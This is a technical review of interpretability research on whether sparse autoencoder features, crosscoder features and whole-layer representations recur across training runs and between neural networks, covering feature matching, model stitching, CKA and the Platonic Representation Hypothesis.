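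None of these studies isolates opaque features that are clean, stable and important to the model, and then checks how often they recur. The capacity model predicts that such features would recur as often as interpretable ones. The image results don't contradict this prediction, because their opaque group contains an unknown number of mixtures and artefacts. Sparse autoencoders help with the mixtures by separating features before matching, although the features they learn can change from one training run to the next.

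## Matching sparse autoencoder features across training runs and models

The least demanding test of whether an SAE feature recurs is to train two SAEs on the same activations from one layer of one model, changing only the SAE's random starting weights. If a feature from one SAE doesn't reappear in the other, there is little reason to expect it in an SAE trained on a different model. However, this failure is evidence about the SAE rather than the network, because the network hasn't changed.

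The test also allows a fairly clean comparison of interpretable and opaque features, because both groups come from the same dictionary. Each feature can be given a detection score and checked for whether it reappears.

### How researchers pair features

SAE features have no fixed order, so the 12th feature in one SAE may correspond to the 9,000th in another. Researchers therefore match features by comparing their decoder directions, which the features add to the reconstruction when active. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream almost always have a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1, so they are very unlikely to reach this threshold by chance, though they often would in a plane.

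The simplest rule matches each feature with its most similar counterpart, so several features can be matched with the same one. One-to-one assignment uses each counterpart at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose features 1 and 2 have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature X, and 0.75 and 0.3 with feature Y. The simplest rule matches both with X. One-to-one assignment matches 1 with Y and 2 with X, for a total of 1.55, because matching 1 with X and 2 with Y would total only 1.2. In practice the two rules give nearly the same results.

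### Shared features in Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the decoder directions and, separately, the encoder directions, which determine what activates a feature. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The larger dictionary may explain some of the drop, because overlap also fell as dictionary size grew on Pythia-160M.

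Comparing more training runs matched some additional features, but with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose then calculated detection scores for the features, which averaged 0.72. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher scores on average, but many of the unshared ones were also interpretable. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. This example shows that a single SAE can miss a feature that people would find easy to describe. The researchers picked it for its high score, so it doesn't indicate how common such features are.

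### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

With only a few runs, it is hard to tell a feature that never reappears from one that was unlucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest entries of the code (here 64) instead of penalizing total activity. The researchers took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features:

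p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a feature whose cosine with feature *i* is at least 0.7) / 95

They called a feature stable if this reappearance probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Most features had a probability near 0 or 1, and the mean was about 0.75. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size without explaining the difference, so the exact shares are uncertain.

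Stable features were more interpretable than unstable ones, and perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. Among features that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negations. In a test of 100 features, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

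"Words starting with Tro" is a clear description, so much of this contrast is between two kinds of interpretable feature. In the human ratings of image dimensions, dimensions for kinds of object also recurred more often than purely visual ones. One possible reason for the split in text is that an SAE can group word fragments in many ways that work about equally well. Some of the unstable explanations do look like arbitrary groupings, such as one for words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of".

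By a rough estimate from the paper's counts, about 87% of features with a detection score above 0.7 were stable, compared with 73% to 77% of those with lower scores, excluding features that were neither stable nor unstable. The range comes from the two sets of stability figures, and the estimate assumes that every feature received a score. A score of 0.7 is easy to reach. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe their test, 12 of the 14 passages for each feature activate it, so a judge that always answered "active" would score 0.86. The perfect scores are therefore better evidence, and they show a larger gap.

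### Whether stable features matter more

Besides describability, the two groups of features differ in how often they activate. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, and the comparison of detection scores didn't adjust for this.

Gerasimov and colleagues adjusted for frequency when they measured importance. In separate trials, they removed *N* stable features or 4*N* unstable ones from the SAE's code, which more than makes up for the unstable features' lower frequency. Removing the stable features did far more damage, both to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. This may be partly because some stable features activate very strongly, and the procedure didn't match features by activation strength.

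Stable features are more interpretable, but they are also more important to the model. Importance, rather than interpretability itself, could therefore explain why interpretable features recur, as in the capacity model that Dravid and colleagues proposed for neurons.

Instability also depends heavily on the type of SAE. The following figures are for SAEs with 16,384 features trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

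| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it also reconstructs less of the activations. It may be more stable because it leaves out the parts of the activations that the other SAE types decompose differently in each run. Allowing more active features in TopK SAEs likewise improved reconstruction and reduced stability.

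Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and was slightly more interpretable, with a mean detection score of 0.85 compared with 0.82.

### Recurring subspaces without recurring features

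If a feature doesn't reappear, the new SAE may not represent that part of the activations at all, or it may represent it with different directions. Suppose three features in one SAE point along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE has learned (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also perpendicular and of length 1. The highest cosine between the two sets is ⅔, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so no feature has a match even though both sets span the same space.

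Unstable features in GPT-2 seem to behave partly like this. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in equally large samples, unstable features effectively filled about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions and stable ones about 80%. They then took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and found that these captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the first's. The comparison between SAEs matters more than the raw overlap, which would be high anyway because a random 500-dimensional subspace captures about 65% of the variance of any directions in 768 dimensions.

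To check that this mechanism can make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features:

1. They created 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one two-dimensional plane.
2. They generated each activation vector by adding up eight of the 100 directions.
3. They trained TopK SAEs on these vectors from different random starts.
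4. They checked whether each true feature had a close match in the SAEs, and whether the learned features reappeared from one SAE to the next.

The SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly every time. The features they learned in the plane containing the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, although the plane itself recurred far more consistently than chance would predict. Sparsity normally pushes an SAE towards the true directions, because other directions need more active entries to represent the same data. With 20 features in two dimensions, many different sets of directions work about equally well, so which set the SAE learns can depend on its random initialization.

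All 20 of these features are real by construction, so a feature that doesn't recur is not necessarily noise. The simulation shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

A list of labelled features is useful for transfer to a second dictionary only if the individual features recur there, whereas a linear map needs only the subspace to recur.

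### Interpretable features in untrained networks

An SAE can also produce interpretable features when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE had similar interpretability scores and reconstructed the activations about equally well. A likely reason is that the activations of a random network still contain information about the input text, so an SAE can find directions that correspond to particular words.

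Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2 and added their measure of stability. Features from the random network could still have high detection scores, but few of them reappeared in other training runs across a wide range of matching thresholds, while SAEs on the trained network had a large group of stable features.

A feature can therefore have a good explanation and still not recur. Some interpretable features in a trained model may be the kind that random weights also produce, which would weaken any link between interpretability and transfer. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same scoring on a randomized network as a routine baseline.

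### Crowded features and more training data

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of a feature's stability within a single SAE. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and tried to predict which of an SAE's features had a match in both of the others. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

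| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest features in the same SAE | 0.816 |
| Contribution to reconstruction when active | 0.802 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Frequency of activity | 0.610 |
| All six statistics tested | 0.869 |

Crowded features were more stable, which surprised the researchers because an isolated direction seems like one that every SAE would have to find. A feature in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. But matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

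This result can be reconciled with the simulation, in which the crowded features were the unstable ones, because the two describe crowding differently. In the simulation, 20 features share a plane that is too small for them, while in Lim and colleagues' measure, a crowded feature is one with similar neighbours, which can happen in a region with plenty of dimensions. Their check on activity also covers features that have matches, whereas the subspace account concerns features without them.

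Lim and colleagues found that a feature's contribution to the reconstruction strongly predicts its stability, while its frequency is only a weak predictor. This suggests that a fair comparison of interpretable and opaque features has to control for that contribution. They didn't measure interpretability, but their results make it more plausible that a feature's importance explains part of the link between detection scores and recurrence.

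More training data affects recurrence and interpretability differently. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. In two of the paper's three examples, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, fully independent runs would probably overlap less.

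Average interpretability didn't rise steadily with the amount of training data, and in several settings SAEs trained on less data scored higher. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were as different from one another as possible, interpretability scores were higher than with random sampling in 79% of comparisons, although reconstruction was worse. Within a dictionary, features that recur tend to have better explanations, but a dictionary with better explanations on average doesn't necessarily have more recurring features.

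### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point the same way and still be active on different inputs, so a match in direction doesn't guarantee that they are interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the model's activations and recorded the change δ in the model's output. Li then removed the feature's match from another SAE instead, recorded the change δ′, and calculated the error:

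ε = (sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² over images) / (sum of ‖δ‖² over images)

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% and 70% across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. Almost none passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

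Even fairly close matches often failed. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed although both their encoder and their decoder directions had cosines above 0.7. A formula for what the two features add at the layer itself helps to explain this:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here *c* is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activity patterns across the images, and *r* is the overall strength of the second feature divided by that of the first. With *r* = 1, the error is about 0.20 when *c* and ρ are both 0.95, and 0.72 when both are 0.8. For given values of *c* and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − *c*²ρ², which occurs when *r* = *c*ρ. So if the directions have a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same parts of every image.

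Requiring a layer error of at most 0.25 predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. The usual 0.7 threshold therefore identifies related features, but many of them wouldn't have the same effect if one replaced the other. Li could not determine whether features that pass keep the same name in the other SAE, because the available labels for objects in the images covered too few features. Whether interpretable features pass more often is still unknown.

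### Matching SAE features between language models

Directions from two separately trained models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own axes. One solution is to fit a map between the models and use it to transfer a trained SAE from one to the other. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a separate SAE for each model and pairs the features whose activity is most correlated on the same text.

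They then compared the arrangement of the paired features. Their main measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its main axes and finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets. It ignores rotation, so it can detect a shared subspace even if the axes differ. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other, gave only 0.195. Related features tend to occupy corresponding regions, but the distances between them are much less similar.

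These scores apply to a small, selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs in which the feature responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens. After they also removed cases where several features had the same partner, 10% to 30% of pairs usually remained. The filtering helped find matching concepts, but it removed most of the features that could serve as the opaque group in an interpretability comparison.

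Lan and colleagues report that including the feature pairs they called "non-concept" greatly lowered the scores, so features without recognizable content may match less well. However, a "non-concept" feature isn't necessarily opaque, since a feature for commas is easy to describe.

They also compared features for particular topics in the two smallest Pythia models. For one pair of middle layers, SVCCA similarity was 0.83 for emotions and 0.65 for calendar terms, while shuffled pairs from the same topics scored 0.15 or less. In two Gemma models, the result for countries was not statistically significant. None of these tests included a group of coherent features that people couldn't name.

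### Crosscoders and the bias towards shared features

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for two models. It resembles the shared SAE that Thasarathan and colleagues trained on image models, except that it computes its code z from both models' activations at once. Each model has its own decoder, so the reconstructions are ĥ_A = D_A z and ĥ_B = D_B z. Model A's share of a feature is the length of the feature's direction in A's decoder divided by the sum of its lengths in both decoders, so lengths of 3 in A and 1 in B give a share of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A share near 0.5 marks a feature as common to both models, and a share near 0 or 1 marks it as specific to one.

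This measure is unreliable because the training objective, like that of the shared SAE, favours entries that help to reconstruct both models. The crosscoder could also combine a feature of one model with a different feature of the other if the two are often active together. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used artificial data with known features to confirm that crosscoders learn model-specific features later in training than shared ones.

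Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, also concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates sharing. They compared two small language models, one of which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and found that many "shared" features had nearly perpendicular directions in the two decoders. This is weak evidence because they trained the models separately. A feature that both models share could point in unrelated directions simply because the models' axes differ.

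The bias can also go the other way. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that crosscoders that penalize total activity can make shared features look specific to one model, which is one reason to limit the number of active features instead. The proportion of features a crosscoder marks as shared therefore depends partly on its training method.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to correct the bias towards sharing by reserving some dictionary entries for reconstructing only one model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they reserved 5% of the entries for Llama and 5% for Qwen, and the rest served both. The method found more of the model-specific features in the artificial data, but usually also produced more false positives.

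They then tested the features of the real models without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and applied it to a feature's direction. They added the original direction to the first model's activations and the mapped direction to the second's, and a language model rated how similarly the two models' answers changed. A feature got the maximum exclusivity score if the effects were completely different.

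Some very interpretable features had the maximum score. One in Qwen controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions on topics such as Tiananmen Square, and one in Llama produced claims of American superiority. A feature can therefore be describable and still lack a counterpart in another capable model. These examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers searched for features whose explanations sounded relevant to behavior. The American superiority feature also didn't appear in every training run of the crosscoder.

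It would be more informative to compare the detection scores of shared and model-specific features, but the average of about 88% that Jiralerspong and Bricken report for their dictionary combines the two groups. A simple comparison could also mislead, because some of the false positives in the artificial data matched no true feature. Entries like that would lower the model-specific group's average even if real model-specific features were just as interpretable as shared ones.

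Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that both models may represent a concept even when the feature for it is specific to one. Llama may represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions well but have no single direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's.

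## Joining two networks and comparing whole representations

Two models can share a concept without having matching directions for it, so some researchers compare whole layers instead. They either connect part of one network to part of another and check whether the combination works, or calculate a similarity score from the two sets of activations. Both approaches cover everything in a layer, including features nobody can describe.

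### How model stitching works

Model stitching feeds the early layers of one network, the sender, into the late layers of another, the receiver:

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network after a chosen layer. Keep the sender's early part and the receiver's late part.
3. Put a simple trainable layer, the stitch, between them. It is usually a linear map plus a constant.
4. Train only the stitch, usually to make the combined network give the correct labels.
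5. Measure the combined network's error on new data and subtract the receiver's original error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images with its own early layers and 7% with the sender's, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means the receiver classifies images at least as accurately with the sender's layers as with its own.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection. One sender had also learned to classify ImageNet photographs, while another had learned to recognize places. Without a stitch, the combined networks were wrong more than 99% of the time, because the two networks' channels don't line up. With one, the error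 rates were:

| AlexNet layers replaced | ImageNet sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 43% |
| First | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers contain generic descriptions of images, which are interchangeable between networks, and that deeper layers are more specific to the task.

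In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) interpreted their results as support for a broader claim, that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario. At the opposite extreme is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals. Networks that differed in their random starting weights could be stitched at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 points between a network trained with labels and one trained without them. Senders that were wider, or had trained for longer or on more data, could even improve the receiver. Untrained senders did badly, especially at deep layers, so the stitch wasn't just learning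 the task by itself.

They also point out that a stitch can ignore useless information, such as 1,000 random numbers appended to the sender's activations. This helps when comparing how well networks do a task, but it is a drawback when studying which features they share. If the sender lacks one of the receiver's features, whether interpretable or opaque, the penalty will reflect this only if the receiver needs that feature for the task.

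### Why a working stitch is weak evidence of shared features

If stitching works because the two networks share features, a layer should match its counterpart in the other network much better than it matches distant layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched every pair in both directions, connecting every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. A late sender layer worked well with almost any earlier receiver layer, even a distant one.

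The researchers considered two explanations. A late layer may already encode the class, so the stitch only has to pass it on. Or the stitch may produce activations unlike the receiver's normal ones that still lead to the right answer. They tested the second explanation by comparing stitched activations with normal ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to confirm it or rule it out.

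Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much better evidence for abnormal activations. They first stitched layers within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. When they trained the stitch on labels, only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a small vision transformer did so. All the other similarity measures they tried scored 100%.

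They then trained a detector for each layer to tell the receiver's normal activations from those produced by unfamiliar images. In most cases the detectors could completely separate stitched activations from normal ones, although the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This happened even for some stitches that connected a layer to itself. These stitches started as the identity map, which is already a perfect match, but training moved them away from it.

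High accuracy after stitching therefore doesn't show that the receiver is using its usual features. A receiver might normally recognize cats partly through a feature for fur, but a stitch could make the receiver output "cat" by giving it a pattern of activity that no photograph would produce.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that stitching can succeed even when the sender has little in common with the receiver. They stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched models trained on other tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers.

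Geometry helps explain the noise result. Suppose there are ten classes and the sender puts each in its own tight cluster. Unless the ten cluster centres are in a special arrangement, a linear map plus a constant can send them to any ten targets. The stitch can therefore map each class to an activation pattern that the receiver classifies correctly, as long as the sender separates the classes, whatever features it uses to do so.

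A failed stitch is more informative. Balogh and Jelasity note that even stitches trained on labels can provide evidence that two representations are *not* similar. The poor results for the places network's deeper layers therefore suggest that those layers either lack something AlexNet needs or hold it in a form that a simple stitch can't use.

### Stricter versions of the test

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which fits the stitch without labels. If a(x) and b(x) are the sender's and receiver's activations on input x, the stitch T minimizes the average distance ‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖. In practice this is a linear regression. They then run the receiver on the result and measure its accuracy as before. Direct matching always passed the self-match test, and when it gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal. Its accuracy also identified the corresponding layer of a separately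 trained convolutional network 66% of the time, compared with 35% for stitches trained on labels. For vision transformers, the figures were only 12% and 10%.

Even under direct matching, two networks that rely on different cues can appear similar. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images that each contained a pixel whose colour indicated the class. The sender relied on the pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary images. The receiver had learned from ordinary images. When the researchers fitted and tested stitches on images with the pixels, the networks appeared very similar at deep layers, whichever objective they used to train the stitches.

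Their solution, invariance-aware stitching, also takes into account what each network ignores:

1. Take a training image x and run it through the sender.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
3. Run the receiver on x′ and record its response.
4. Train the stitch to produce that response from the sender's activations on x′.
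5. Test the stitched network on real images.

If the sender uses only the coloured pixel, x′ may contain the right pixel and otherwise resemble noise. The receiver won't detect a cat in it, so the stitch can't learn to connect the sender's "cat" activations with the receiver's. In the experiment, similarity between these two networks fell to chance. The scores also fell as the sender became less like the receiver. A copy of the receiver scored highest, followed by a network with different starting weights, one first trained without labels, and the network that used the coloured pixels.

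This makes the test better suited to determining whether networks share features, but it's also quite strict, because two networks could both have a feature for fur and still respond differently to an artificial image. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check the method against. They also studied only image classifiers.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, instead clarify what a stitching penalty measures. Usable information is the amount by which a representation lowers the best prediction loss that a given family of predictors can reach. With a fixed receiver and a given family of stitches, they prove that:

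usable information in the receiver's layer but not the sender's = max(0, best stitched loss − receiver's own loss)

If the receiver's loss is 0.2 and the best stitch gives 0.5, the receiver's layer has 0.3 units of information about the labels that no allowed stitch can get from the sender. This measures only what the sender lacks, and the sender could also contain much that the receiver doesn't, so Almudévar and Ortega stitch both ways and keep the lower score. If the stitched network retains 98% of the receiver's accuracy in one direction and 40% in the other, the similarity is 0.40. Across 12,459 pairs of layers, the two directions often gave quite different results.

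Stitching in both directions would address much of the problem Hernandez and colleagues found, because early senders did poorly with late receivers. It might not detect networks that use different cues, because each network can supply the correct class to the other on images with both cues. Almudévar and Ortega also trained their unconstrained linear stitches on classification loss, so these stitches could produce abnormal activations too.

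They also show that similarity depends on how detailed the task is. When they used the same activations to predict 20 broad groups instead of 100 classes, pairs of layers almost always looked more similar. The strictest task is to reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's. If this works in both directions, the layers are interchangeable for any task, though layers that fail this test can still be interchangeable for a particular task. Reconstruction is therefore a more relevant test than predicting labels for opaque features, which may be unrelated to the labels.

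### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also compare layers without building a stitch, by running the same inputs through two models and checking whether both arrange them in a similar way. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, one measure of this similarity, can be used to put an upper limit on the error after stitching.

A common version is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it uses a table K of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, adjusted so that each row and column averages zero. It then compares the two tables:

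CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries in K_A and K_B) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Another measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average fraction of an input's *k* nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its *k* nearest in the other. Both measures can compare an image model with a language model if one receives pictures and the other their captions.

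CKA is sensitive to differences that a linear stitch can undo. Suppose model A represents two independent features equally strongly, and model B represents the second five times as strongly as the first. A linear stitch can convert one representation into the other perfectly, but their CKA is only about 0.73. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives a more realistic example with linear autoencoders, small networks that compress inputs and reconstruct them. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the runs learned the same subspace, but none of 500 pairs had a CKA of 0.99 or more, even in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached that threshold. Two models can therefore have a low CKA because they represent the same features at different strengths.

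In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes it as the hypothesis that larger models' representations become more similar, even across images and text, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The main evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

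If the hypothesis is true, opaque features that track real regularities should converge along with interpretable ones. The hypothesis therefore gives no particular reason to expect interpretable features to transfer better, except where the opaque ones are noise or accidents of training.

### Whether the convergence survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues argue that two statistical effects can make larger models look more similar than they are. The first is width. With a limited number of inputs, even unrelated activations have a CKA above zero, and this chance level rises with the number of dimensions. If two layers each have an effective dimension of 100, then with 1,024 inputs their expected CKA after random pairing is 100/1,023, or about 0.10. With the same inputs, neighbour overlap has a chance level of *k*/1,023 regardless of width.

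The second effect comes from depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 chances of a high score by luck, and deeper models give more.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle which caption goes with which picture and recalculate the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and take roughly the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is:

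calibrated score = max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs, the same number as the original study. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. But the models didn't agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

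You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two models had in common survived calibration and generally increased with capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend flattened. They concluded that models converge on relations at both scales but much less on distances.

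The spanning tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links overlapped more than chance would predict, but their overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

The same paper also challenges the calibration. When researchers calibrate the highest score over many layers, the threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the highest observed score. Suppose a small model has an observed score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so calibration reverses their order.

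Calibration did change the trends in several families of language models. These are the average correlations between language-model size and CKA with the vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its original trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Using a simpler method to normalize the activations also reversed the mid-layer trends for BLOOMZ, for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

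Even the more robust neighbour result shows only modest agreement. With 256 images and ten neighbours each, vision and language models had a median overlap of 0.091, or about one shared neighbour in ten. With 16,384 images, it was 0.0085. Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, had interpreted a similar drop as a sign that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger set. The overlap expected by chance also falls, from about 0.039 in the smaller set to 0.0006 in the larger one, so agreement rose from about 2 times chance to 14 times.

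### Why whole-layer scores can't separate interpretable and opaque features

Suppose two models each have a layer with two independent features. One feature, with a variance of 3, is the same in both models. The other has a variance of 1 and is unrelated between them. The CKA of the two layers is 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9. The score is the same whether the shared feature is interpretable and the others are opaque or the reverse, so it doesn't show which kind of feature transfers better.

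The example also shows that CKA gives most weight to features with high variance. An important feature with low variance could be missing from one model with almost no effect on the score. Stitching penalties instead give most weight to the features the receiver needs for its task. Neither weighting depends on whether people can describe a feature.

A sparse autoencoder could make these methods more informative by dividing a layer's activations into three parts: the contribution of features with high detection scores, that of features with low scores, and the reconstruction error. Researchers could compare or stitch each part separately, or send single features through the stitch. They would have to calibrate CKA separately for each part, because a part that spreads over more dimensions has a higher CKA by chance.

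## Carrying single features from one language model to another

A linear map that translates one network's layer into another's also translates every direction in that layer. Researchers can therefore map a single feature from one language model to another and check whether it detects or causes the same thing there. This gives a separate result for each feature, which whole-layer scores can't do. So far, though, they have mostly tested features they could already describe, such as a direction for refusing a request.

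### How a linear map carries a feature

Suppose researchers have found a feature in a source model and want to use it in a target model. They run both models on the same text, record the residual stream activations hₛ and hₜ, and fit a map in each direction by regression:

- Source to target: hₜ ≈ Mhₛ + m
- Target to source: hₛ ≈ Nhₜ + n

The matrix N is usually not the exact inverse of M, because the two residual streams often have different widths.

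Researchers add a steering vector v to a model's activations to change its behavior, and they use the forward map to carry it to the target model. Because v is a difference between two activations, the constant m cancels and the carried vector is Mv. A probe w scores a source activation by the dot product w·hₛ, so using it on a target activation requires the reverse map, which takes that activation back to the source. The score is then w·(Nhₜ + n), which is the same as applying the probe Nᵀw directly to the target activation and adding the constant w·n.

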